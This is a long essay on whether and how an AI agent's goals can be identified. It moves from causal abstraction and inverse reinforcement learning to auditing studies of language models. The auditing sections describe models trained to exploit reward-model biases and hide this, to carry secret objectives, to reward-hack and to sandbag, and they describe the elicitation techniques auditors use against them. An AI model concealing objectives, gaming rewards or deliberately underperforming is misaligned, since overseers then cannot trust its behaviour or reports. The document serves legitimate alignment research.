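The best-motivated restriction is that the map must generalise. Researchers would find the map using some inputs, then test it, unchanged, on others. A goal is supposed to explain what an agent does in new situations, so a map that works only in the mazes used to find it gives little reason to attribute a goal. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on the task about names failed when they tested it with different names. Geiger and colleagues, however, reported in 2025 that locating an algorithm's variables in a language model helped to predict how the model would do on unfamiliar versions of a task.

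The strength of this test depends heavily on how much the new inputs differ from the original ones. Sutter and colleagues' maps for random networks worked on new examples of the same kind, so an ordinary held-out test would not have exposed them. For a maze agent, a harder test would use new layouts, new colours of cheese and junctions in other parts of the maze. Several maps could still pass, since requiring a map to generalise well rules out some candidates but may leave more than one.

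Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still define implementation without restricting the map. Even a bizarre map gives perfect control of the network in principle, because it specifies exactly what to change to get each effect. A purely interventionist view of explanation requires nothing more. Anyone who wants to exclude such maps therefore needs a reason from outside the theory, such as an account of what makes a variable natural or a representation genuine. Geiger and colleagues base their own reason on prediction. They hold that a true claim of implementation can explain very little, and that it explains more when the variables are ones the network uses to handle new inputs.

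If they are right, a realist about the network's goal has to claim more than "this network implements a cheese-seeking algorithm." The realist should claim that a map fixed in advance lets us predict what the agent will do in mazes and after swaps that weren't used to choose the map.

### Goals of a whole system

Causal abstraction can also relate a model of several agents to a model of a single agent with its own goal. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, apply it to actor-critic training, the method used to train the CoinRun agent. The actor's objective is to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic's objective is to predict reward accurately, so neither aims to maximise reward. But a simpler model, in which one agent chooses actions to maximise reward, is a valid abstraction of the two together, so a system can have a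 goal that none of its parts has.

Under their definition, something is an agent if it responds rationally to some utility function. This is too broad, because any behaviour is rational for an agent that values every outcome equally. They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent, which must also behave differently in at least two circumstances. This excludes a device that always does the same thing, but many goals can still fit the same behaviour.

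### Causal emergence

In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi measured how much causal influence a system has at each level of description, rather than asking whether a particular higher-level description fits. They argued that the higher level sometimes has more causal influence, and called this causal emergence.

Their measure is effective information. One puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and asks how much the state one chose tells an observer about the next state. In symbols, with H for uncertainty in bits,

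$$EI=H(\text{next})-H(\text{next}\mid\text{state set})$$

Take a system with four states. From A, B or C, it moves to A, B or C with equal probability. From D, it always stays in D. If one sets each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. After setting A, B or C, which happens three quarters of the time, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty remain, and after setting D none does. So

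$$EI=2-\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 3\approx 0.81\text{ bits}$$

Merging A, B and C into one state, M, gives a system that always goes from M to M and from D to D. The current state fully determines the next, so setting M and D half the time each gives an effective information of 1 bit. By this measure, the merged description has more causal influence than the detailed one.

The gain does not require random transitions. If A, B and C all led to A every time, the figures would be the same, so the measure could also detect emergence in a network's deterministic arithmetic.

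It does depend on how often one sets each state. Setting M and D equally often means setting D half the time, but at the detailed level one set D only a quarter of the time. Using the same frequencies at both levels removes the difference:

| How often one sets A, B, C and D | Detailed level | Merged level |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

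In general, merging states at fixed frequencies can lose information but never add any. A defender can reply that trying every available option equally often is the natural way to experiment at each level, and that what counts as an option depends on the level. That is a reasonable way to compare two control panels, one with four buttons and one with two. But the gain then depends partly on how someone chose to experiment, so it is weak evidence that the higher level has influence the lower level lacks.

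### Emergence and reward in trained agents

Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, looked for a link between emergence and learning. They used a different measure of emergence, which estimates how much information a whole system carries about its future beyond what its parts carry separately. They applied it to a layer of 64 activations in each agent, averaging the activations in each half of the layer to keep the calculation manageable. The agents were trained on six tasks, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. For each task, they used two network designs and two training methods, and ran every combination ten times.

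They then scored whether the long-run change in emergence went in the direction associated with higher reward, on a scale from −1 to 1. The scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 on the three simplest tasks, and were 0.35 and 0.49 on two walking tasks and −0.95 on the survival game. Over short periods, emergence and reward were almost unrelated. Standard statistics of the activations, such as their entropy, had similar long-run scores.

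On all six tasks, emergence in the first fifth of training predicted an agent's final reward better than any one of these statistics. The statistics combined predicted it better than emergence did on four tasks, and adding emergence to them improved the prediction on three. Pigozzi and Levin say their results don't establish whether emergence drives learning. It may be a convenient summary of several other changes that happen as an agent learns.

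Even a perfect correlation with reward would not show which goal an agent is pursuing, since a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker would have earned the same reward in the original training mazes. The measure also uses only the activations, so someone could calculate it without knowing that the maze contained cheese. The four-state system has the same limitation, because if M stood for "heading for the cheese" and D for "heading for the corner", swapping the labels would leave every figure unchanged. Finding out which label is right requires relating the states to something outside the agent, for instance by moving the cheese.

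## Inferring an objective from behaviour or from parameters

Moving the cheese shows whether a maze agent follows it, but may still leave the agent's objective in doubt. The agent may have a definite objective that the evidence doesn't identify, or it may have no definite objective at all. The first possibility is like the question of whether Shakespeare had a mole on his left shoulder, which has an answer even though nobody knows it. The second is like asking whether Hamlet had one, which no archive could answer because nothing in the play settles it.

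If two candidate goals for a network predict the same moves in every maze tested so far, a new kind of maze may distinguish them. If they predict the same moves in every possible maze, only evidence from the network's internals could. If they also imply the same things about the network's internals, history and surroundings, it is hard to see how they would differ.

### Inferring a reward from choices

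Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by inferring from observed behaviour the reward an agent seems to pursue. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reports that the first such algorithms, from 2000 and 2004, looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. A method from 2008 has mostly replaced them, and it assumes that the agent is "noisily rational", meaning it usually picks better options but sometimes worse ones.

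An observer inferring a reward from an agent's behaviour needs a rule for choosing among candidates, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, if every outcome earns a reward of zero, all behaviour is optimal, including whatever the agent did.

Noisy rationality narrows the options but leaves a gap. Suppose an agent at a fork chooses the cheese over the corner 90 per cent of the time. On this model,

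$$P(\text{cheese})=\frac{e^{\beta r_{\text{cheese}}}}{e^{\beta r_{\text{cheese}}}+e^{\beta r_{\text{corner}}}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta\,(r_{\text{cheese}}-r_{\text{corner}})=\ln 9\approx 2.2$$

where *r* is the reward for each outcome and β, as in MacDermott and colleagues' measure, is how reliably the agent acts on its rewards. The data fix only the product. If β is 1, the agent values the cheese 2.2 units more than the corner. If β is 0.5, the difference is 4.4 units. If β is −1, the agent values the *corner* 2.2 units more and usually picks what it likes less. Observers rule out the last option by assuming that β is positive, which is sensible, but the choices themselves don't show it.

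### What better experiments can recover

In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh divided the ambiguity in inferring a reward from behaviour into two kinds. As Armstrong and Mindermann explain, one kind arises because adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. This is harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The other kind arises because the agent never faced a choice that would distinguish between the candidate rewards. Observing an optimal agent in environments with every possible set of rules would remove this second kind.

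Suppose an agent plans perfectly and values a reward 10 per cent less for each step it takes to reach it. Researchers let it choose between the cheese and the corner, and gradually move the cheese further away. The agent chooses the cheese when it is up to four steps further away than the corner, and chooses the corner when the cheese is five or more steps further. The agent must therefore value the cheese between 1.52 and 1.69 times as much as the corner, since 1/0.9⁴ ≈ 1.52 and 1/0.9⁵ ≈ 1.69.

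Arghal and colleagues say such experiments assume that the agent sees its whole environment, maximises its reward perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and that the observer can design those environments. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

### When the observer misjudges the agent

The estimate for the cheese assumed that the agent discounts by 10 per cent a step. If it really discounts by 20 per cent, the same choices imply that the cheese is worth between 2.44 and 3.05 times as much as the corner. Observing more choices between single objects would not reveal the mistake, because for every discount rate there is a set of rewards that predicts those choices equally well. Mazes where the agent can collect several objects in turn might reveal it.

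Arghal and colleagues cite Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) for the general problem that these methods misdescribe how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Economists face a similar problem when they infer what people want from what they buy. If they assume that people choose rationally, they will read mistakes as preferences. Some researchers have tried to infer an agent's preferences together with its biases, such as short-sighted planning, but they have to specify the possible biases in advance.

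An observer can also be wrong about the agent's beliefs. According to Arghal and colleagues, Alexis Bellot and co-authors proved in 2025 that differences between an agent's internal model of the world and its real environment, and changes in the conditions it operates in, strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour. An agent that goes to the corner in every maze may want to reach the corner, or it may want the cheese and "believe" that the cheese is always in the corner, even when the image of the maze shows it elsewhere. The original training mazes never penalised such a belief, though it sounds strange.

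The two descriptions lead to the same prediction for the next maze, but to different predictions if further training taught the agent to check where the cheese is. An agent that wanted the cheese would start going to it, while one that wanted the corner would keep going to the corner. An observer can't tell from the current agent's moves which prediction is right.

### Any reward can fit any behaviour

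Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about inferring what people want, but their argument applies to any agent. They give the observer every advantage, by supposing that it already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. They call this complete rule of behaviour the policy, π. They describe the agent as a reward function R together with a planner p, which takes in a reward and produces a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if

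$$p(R)=\pi$$

Their first theorem is that, for any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π when given that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. So even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward, unless the observer assumes something about how the agent plans.

For an agent that always takes the shortest path to the cheese, the compatible pairs include these:

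| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Looks ahead and picks the best route | 1 for reaching the cheese |
| Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the agent actually makes, 0 for any other |
| Makes the same moves whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the agent actually makes, 0 for any other |
| Looks ahead and picks the worst route | −1 for reaching the cheese |

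Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three rows degenerate. In the second, the agent is perfectly rational and wants only to do what it does. In the third, it is indifferent to everything. In the fourth, it hates everything it does and perfectly minimises its own reward.

One would expect Occam's razor to remove such oddities. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any pair can be:

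1. Given any compatible pair, a short program can produce the policy by feeding the reward to the planner.
2. Given the policy, a short program can build each of the degenerate pairs.
3. So each degenerate pair needs a program at most slightly longer than that of the simplest compatible pair.

The last row of the table, which reverses both the planner and the reward, is a separate case. The reversal takes only a few extra symbols, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite.

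The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which their favourite pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. They also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is usually more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence for this is about people. In one study, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic model of a human planner would have to include the size of every such effect.

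The consequences could be serious for a system meant to help the agent. Suppose a helper must open one of two boxes. One is worth +1 to the agent and the other −1, but the helper has no idea which is which. Whichever box it opens, the agent could end up 2 units worse off than with the other. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst-case expected loss to 1, and no strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result, in which some reward makes the helper's loss at least half of the largest loss possible, whatever the helper does.

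### Whether there is still a fact to find

Armstrong and Mindermann begin by defining a person as a planner and a reward, which suggests there is a true pair to find. But they describe a "reasonable" pair as one that fits human judgements about rationality, and cite evidence that these judgements vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. They conclude that people who agree about one another's motives must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone.

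A strict interpretationist holds that there are no facts about an agent's goals beyond its behaviour and the best interpretation of that behaviour. If interpretations this different each fit all of the behaviour, then either the agent has no definite goal, or our shared assumptions about rationality help to determine what its goal is. The result is also a problem for choosing between descriptions by length alone, because descriptions without any real goal will always be among the shortest.

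Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss this, but someone who takes goals to be internal states can argue that the rows of the table could describe machines that behave alike but differ inside, as a planning agent differs from a list of its moves. Moving the "1" from the cheese to the corner would redirect a machine that plans with its stored reward, but not one that ignores that reward. The theorem shows that we can't tell such machines apart by their behaviour, but it leaves open whether they differ internally.

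The pair with everything reversed looks more like a change of notation than a rival explanation. A machine might store a number for each route and pick the route with the lowest number. Engineers would call that number a cost, rather than conclude that the machine was trying to do as badly as possible.

The indifferent planner may not be a real rival either, at least for simple agents. The shortest program that makes the cheese-seeker's moves in every maze presumably searches for a route to the cheese. The "indifferent" planner would have to contain that search, with the cheese as its target, so it would still have the goal.

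### What the parameters add

Anyone with a network's parameters can work out how the agent would move in a maze that nobody has built. If two networks make the same moves but have different internal goals, the difference must be in their parameters, unless it lies in their history or surroundings.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a network's objective can be read from its parameters. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to tell apart two clouds of points, whose positions and spreads differed between the tasks. A straight boundary could separate the clouds in each task, so training was sure to succeed. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for reliable results, both kinds of probe did no better than chance.

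Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that "goals are not directly encoded" in the weights, because a network can realise the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. They acknowledge that the probes' biases might explain the failure, but think this less likely because both kinds failed.

What the failure shows depends on a detail missing from the August 2025 version of the paper, which calls the networks "linear feed-forward" without saying how many layers they had. In a linear network with two layers, multiplying the two sets of weights together gives everything the network computes (apart from any constants it adds). But different weights can have the same product:

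$$\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}2&1\end{bmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{bmatrix}2&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}2&1\end{bmatrix}$$

These two networks give the same output for every input, although a probe that reads the raw weights sees two different lists of numbers.

A linear probe can fail to identify even a tiny network's task from its weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *w* and then by *v*, and that one task needs *vw* = 1 and the other needs *vw* = −1. Training might produce the weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for the first task, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for the second. Each weight is positive in half the solutions to each task, so no linear probe can classify all four solutions correctly, although the product of the two weights identifies the task.

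A non-linear probe could learn to multiply two numbers, but with larger layers it would have to learn from at most 1,000 examples which of many weights to combine, and how. The failure of both probes is therefore only weak evidence that the information is absent. A simple check would be to multiply each network's layers together and use the product as the probe's input.

If the networks had only one layer, this explanation wouldn't work, since a one-layer linear network has no hidden units to rearrange. A failure there would be more surprising, and might mean that many boundaries solved each task or that one boundary often solved both.

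A more direct objection is that someone could run each network on a few points from both tasks and see which ones it labelled correctly. If this revealed the task, the weights must have contained the information. If it didn't, because the network happened to solve both tasks, the weights might hold no trace of which one it was trained on. In that case, the probe would have missed a fact about the network's history rather than a goal.

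Rajcic and Søgaard are right that goals are not "directly encoded" in a network's parameters, if that means that a particular weight always marks a given goal. A realist has no reason to expect such a weight, since different sets of weights can implement the same goal. It is also a stretch to call the tasks in their examples goals, since the networks classify points and don't pursue anything.

### Reading weights in a better format

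Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, faced a similar ambiguity in low-rank adapters, which developers use to modify a large model cheaply. Instead of retraining the whole model, they train two thin matrices, B and A, and add their product to one of the model's large matrices. For any invertible matrix G,

$$(BG)(G^{-1}A)=BA$$

so infinitely many pairs of matrices make exactly the same change to the model. Han and colleagues first convert each pair into a standard form that depends only on the product, and then train a network to read it.

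Han and colleagues tested this on adapters for an image generator, each trained on pictures of faces with particular attributes. The reader had to identify those attributes from the weights, without running the model. It scored 89.6 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while three methods that read the raw matrices scored between 49.1 and 60.7. When they removed the conversion, the reader's performance fell almost to the level of those methods. An earlier method that handled the ambiguity differently scored 89.5, which suggests that the improvement came from removing the ambiguity.

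This experiment resembles Rajcic and Søgaard's, except that the researchers also tried a better format. How much that format helped depended on the property being predicted. Predictions of how accurately an adapter would answer science questions already correlated with the true accuracy at 0.72 to 0.92 when made from the raw matrices, compared with 0.99 when made from the converted ones. For adapters trained on texts expressing different emotions, even the new method scored only 61.3 on the scale from 50 to 100.

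Adapters are also an easier case than networks trained from different random starts. All of the image adapters in the main test modified the same base model, so a given row of the large matrix meant the same thing for each of them. Rows don't correspond in this way between two maze agents trained separately. Han and colleagues inferred what an adapter learned from and how well it worked, not its objective. They warn against using such tools for definitive judgements about a model's intent.

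### Training models to describe their own changes

Another approach is to train a model to describe changes to its own weights. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small changes to the weights of a language model. Each change made the model mention a particular topic, such as basketball, only when a message began with a secret code. They used 4,660 of these changes to train a single adapter that made an altered model name its topic when asked, and tested it on the remaining 100. For one of the base models, another language model rated how close the answers were to the true topic, and the average rating was 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

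However, an adapter trained on hidden topics was almost useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, and the reverse was also true. When asked for the secret codes, the method got none of 100 right in any of the five models tested. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding the trigger may be much harder than finding the behaviour, just as it can be easy to see that a program sometimes prints "yes" but very hard to find the password that triggers it. The trigger for a learned objective can matter as much as the behaviour, because a developer wants to know when a model will act on the objective.

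The altered model has to run to answer, so this is not quite reading its parameters. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter works from the weights or from the activations they produce.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger models and more varied behaviours, and added a training stage that rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. The adapters worked on models trained quite differently from those used to train the adapters. With Qwen3 models, the share of correct reports about new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7 per cent in the smallest model to 77.3 per cent in the largest. On another test, a much smaller adapter, confined to a single layer, achieved 68.9 per cent of the full adapter's performance, which suggests that the altered models already contained the information in a form that was easy to put into words.

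These adapters also produce many false reports. Applied to a model with none of the behaviours in their training set, they tend to report one anyway. They can also reveal a model's behaviours without revealing its objective. One tested model had learned dozens of habits that all exploited flaws in the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 such habits, but never that it was pursuing a high score.

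Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, compared reading weights with running them. They tried to recover written instructions, for tasks such as reviewing code, from adapters that encoded them. One method read only the weights and picked the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 adapters tested. Writing the document out was far harder. A method that translated weights into text recovered 22.7 per cent of the instructions when given the right adapter and 22.5 per cent when given the wrong one. It was mostly writing plausible instructions, and the weights contributed about one bit of information.

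Running the adapter inside its model and training the combination to write the document recovered 39 to 44 per cent, compared with under 2 per cent with the wrong adapter. But the best results came from adapters whose training had stored the document's text. This kind of method recovered just 1 to 2 per cent when training had only taught the model to behave as the document said. A learned objective is more like this latter case, since developers don't normally train a network to recite its goal.

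For adapters of the second kind, an AI agent ran the model with and without the adapter and wrote instructions based on the differences. In a simulated household, these instructions restored 58 to 71 per cent of the adapter's improvement. When the right behaviour was easy to guess, though, an agent that never saw the adapter did equally well by trial and error. The method that works best here is therefore a careful form of behavioural testing, so it has the same ambiguities as other ways of inferring goals from behaviour.

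A trained reader's reports depend on the examples used to teach it. Shenoy and colleagues labelled each training model with a description of its behaviour, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. Anyone training a similar reader on maze agents would have to choose between labelling the corner-seeker "I go to the corner" and "I want the cheese and expect it in the corner". The reader would learn to give the kind of description used in its labels, so its report on a new agent could not show which description was correct.

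## Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Researchers can test methods for finding a model's objective by training a model to have a particular objective, then asking people who haven't been told the objective to identify it. They call this an auditing game. The best-known example is in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published in 2025.

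### The 2025 game

The researchers planted the objective by training a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so, according to *open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, a post announcing a public copy of the model. A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers use its predictions as the reward when they train an assistant. Biases are systematic errors in these predictions. For example, if a reward model overrates answers that agree with the user, training can teach the assistant to flatter.

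Anthropic made the copy from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a language model with public parameters, and trained it in the same three stages as the original. In the first stage, the model learned from synthetic documents that described 52 reward-model biases. It could therefore learn about the biases as facts, separately from any training to act on them.

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report. Some of the techniques from this study exploit the fact that a model may keep its secret only when it speaks as the assistant. The investigator asks it to write the user's next message instead of a reply, or gives it raw text to continue with no conversation at all. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, add that writing the opening words of the model's answer for it yielded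 partial hints. It also helps to look inside such models for concepts that are active although nothing in the prompt mentions them, according to Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*

The game showed that people can find a planted objective of this kind, but four attempts on one model are too few to estimate how often they would succeed.

### One objective or many habits

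A model that exploits 40 biases might have the single objective of a high score from the reward model, or it might have 40 separate habits. The most informative test is whether it also exploits biases that its training never taught it to exploit. Separate habits would not apply to the new biases, but a model that has the objective of a high score, and has information about what raises it, has the same reason to exploit the new biases as the old ones. Anthropic tested how its copy generalised and concluded that the model had internalised the objective.

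Some invented numbers show how strong this evidence can be. Suppose training covers 40 biases, the model has only read about another 12, and it exploits 8 of those 12. Suppose also that a model with separate habits would exploit each new bias with a probability of 10 per cent, and a model with a single objective would do so with a probability of 70 per cent. The result is then about 71,000 times more likely if the model has a single objective:

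$$\frac{0.7^8\times 0.3^4}{0.1^8\times 0.9^4}\approx 71{,}000$$

This treats the 12 biases as independent, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence. A defender of habits could better object that habits spread to similar cases. Someone who has learned to flatter people about their essays will probably flatter them about their poems. If habits had a 50 per cent chance of spreading to each new bias, the same result would be only 1.9 times more likely if the model had a single objective than if it had habits. The strength of the test therefore depends on how much the new biases differ from the old ones.

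Another objection is that the documents may have trained the behaviour themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues found that documents describing a fictitious assistant's behaviour were enough to make a model behave that way when it played that assistant. Training on documents about all 52 biases may therefore have partly trained the model to show each of them. This objection is weaker if the documents described only the reward model's errors, because such descriptions are further from instructions than descriptions of the trained model's own conduct.

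Models don't always generalise in this way, which makes it more informative when they do. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models to exploit some of 26 kinds of exploitable checker in coding problems. Qwen models then exploited the other kinds significantly more often, but only when the prompt explicitly asked them to cheat. GPT-OSS models did so whether or not the prompt asked. The Qwen models seem to have become better at cheating without becoming more inclined to do it, whereas the change in the GPT-OSS models looks more like a new tendency.

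A sharper test would change what the model believes. Researchers could tell it that the developers have corrected one of the old biases, and describe a new one. A model that wants high scores should stop exploiting the old bias and start exploiting the new one at once, while a habit should persist until further training removes it. A defender of the habit explanation could still say that the model has one very general habit of doing whatever it believes will raise its score. But a habit that combines with beliefs to produce new behaviour works much as a desire does, so the two explanations would barely differ.

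### What an auditor can establish

An auditor who says "this model wants to score well with its reward model" might have evidence for any of these claims:

- The description predicts what the model does, including in situations that the auditor did not use to arrive at it.
- Some state inside the model carries the relevant information, such as what the reward model favours.
- That state makes the difference, so changing it would change the model's behaviour in the way the description implies.

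The test with new biases supports only the claim about prediction. A probe can support the claim that a state carries the information, but showing that the state affects the model's behavior requires an intervention such as steering, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to the activations.

The evidence a developer needs depends on what the developer plans to do. A good prediction of the model's behavior is enough for delaying a release or restricting the model's use. If an assistant reliably misleads people whenever doing so raises its score, the developer can take these steps without knowing where in the network the tendency lies. Monitoring for the tendency requires an internal state that carries information about it and will continue to do so after release, but that state need not cause the behavior. A smoke alarm likewise detects a fire from smoke, which does not cause the fire.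 Only a developer who plans to remove the objective by editing the state needs evidence that the state causes the behavior.

A developer can also use a good prediction as the basis for retraining, but then needs to audit the model again, preferably with methods not used in the retraining, because the retraining may have removed the signs of the behaviour without removing the behaviour itself.

Unlike in the cases above, a developer who releases a model because an audit found nothing needs to know how likely the audit was to find a hidden objective if there was one.

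### How often auditors find planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to measure this. Each plays a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, half with a milder method and half with one that explicitly penalised confessions. This training made the models confess much less often, but they all still showed their behaviour more than the original Llama model did.

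The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. After questioning a model, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if a third model judged any of them correct. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, many prompts at a time | 58.0% |
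| The model's guesses at the user's next message, many at a time | 53.2% |
| Openings that the model had to continue, many at a time | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tool for provoking bad behaviour | 30.9% |

A helper model wrote the prompts for the three best tools. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. It never tried raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

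Tools that read or alter activations helped with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On these models, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. The average success rate on these was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

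These differences matter to a developer whose audit finds nothing. Suppose that the developer initially puts the chance of a hidden objective at 20 per cent, and that audits never raise false alarms. On the easiest models, the best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs. A clean result from such an audit would reduce that chance to about 3 per cent. If the audit succeeds only 22.2 per cent of the time, a clean result reduces it to about 16 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models.

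Even when an internal tool helps, it may not establish anything about causes. One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about proposals to regulate AI. In one of the models trained on documents, the investigator found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can label. The tool showed features related to AI governance, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias emerged. The features suggested a hypothesis, and the model's answers confirmed it. The result was a description that predicts behaviour, and the investigator reached the same description in 15 of 16 runs with two of the tools that only vary the prompts.

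*Pando* (2026) warns that comparisons between auditing tools can mislead. If an auditor could have learned the answer by asking the model better questions, a tool that inspects the model's internals may seem to help only because it led to better questions. *Pando* therefore gives every auditor the same ten questions and answers, and controls whether the model's explanations of its decisions are faithful, misleading or absent. When the explanations were faithful, questioning alone did at least as well as every internal tool.

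An audit's result can also depend on how readily a model states its planted bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models for a medical setting, and had an AI agent try to find them. When the agent had no tools for inspecting a model's internals, its success correlated at 0.79 with how readily the model put its bias into words. A high score may therefore mean that the model stated its bias readily, rather than that the auditor is good at finding biases that models seldom state.

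### Training models to confess

Another approach is to train the model to disclose more. Li and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples. In each one, the model answers a factual question, incorrectly in half of them, and then truthfully says whether its answer was correct.

They then gave it four long tasks. In each, they added a secret objective to the user's, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline, and told the model not to reveal it. Afterwards they questioned the model. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret objective and revealed none of the details. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, made false confessions in at most 1 per cent of cases, and revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives detected with the share of confessions that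 are true, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original. Giving the fine-tuned model an innocent cover story made no difference in three of the four tasks.

The fine-tuning changed what the model disclosed but did not make it any less likely to carry out its secret objective. That is useful to an auditor, but the objective was written in the model's instructions. Li and colleagues also asked the fine-tuned model about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out, and it still did much better than the original. It had not pursued those objectives itself, but it could read them. The experiment therefore shows that the fine-tuning got the model to disclose text in its context, which is much easier than reporting a goal that exists only in its parameters. Li and colleagues say that their results may not extend to objectives acquired in training, and that a model might pursue such an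 objective without being able to put it into words.

Some of the confessions may reflect weaker obedience rather than honesty, because confessing also meant disobeying the system's instructions. When the system's instructions conflicted with the user's, the original model followed the system's 72 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model did so 61 per cent of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour. They trained two small models to predict whether a change to a prompt would change their own answers and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. At least for models of that size, trained self-reports seem to draw on evidence that an outsider could also learn from.

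### When nobody has the answer key

Researchers running an auditing game can check the auditors' answer because they planted the hidden objective, but a developer auditing an ordinary model has no known answer to check against.

The answer key can also be wrong, because it records what the researchers trained the model to do, which may differ from what the model learned. An auditing game on the maze agent that used the designers' intention as the key would have scored "it wants the cheese" as correct and "it wants the corner" as wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues check that each model shows its planted behaviour, but they acknowledge that an investigator might find a real fault that Llama already had, and the scoring would count that as a failure.

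Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow training on one quirk leaves behind out-of-place concepts that tools can detect by reading activations. To test whether the same tools work on behaviour that nobody planted, Karvonen and colleagues collected odd responses from ordinary models and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread what a short function does in 26 of 30 attempts because of the names of its inputs, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

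They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools for reading activations than with the conversation alone, although all three had worked in auditing games. The tools usually showed both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never how the two were connected. One tool's output contained an explicit statement of the right kind of causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. In the terms used above, the tools found states that carry information but did not show which of them made the difference. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictor intervene on the activations, because doing so would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

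A model with a natural objective may also lack a clear concept of what it is doing, which a model with a planted one can have. In another game, the hidden behaviour was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* notes that some techniques worked better on a model that probably had a clearer concept of itself as sandbagging, and that models in real cases might have no such concept. An auditor who relies on the model's own idea of what it is doing could then find nothing, even if the behaviour is systematic.

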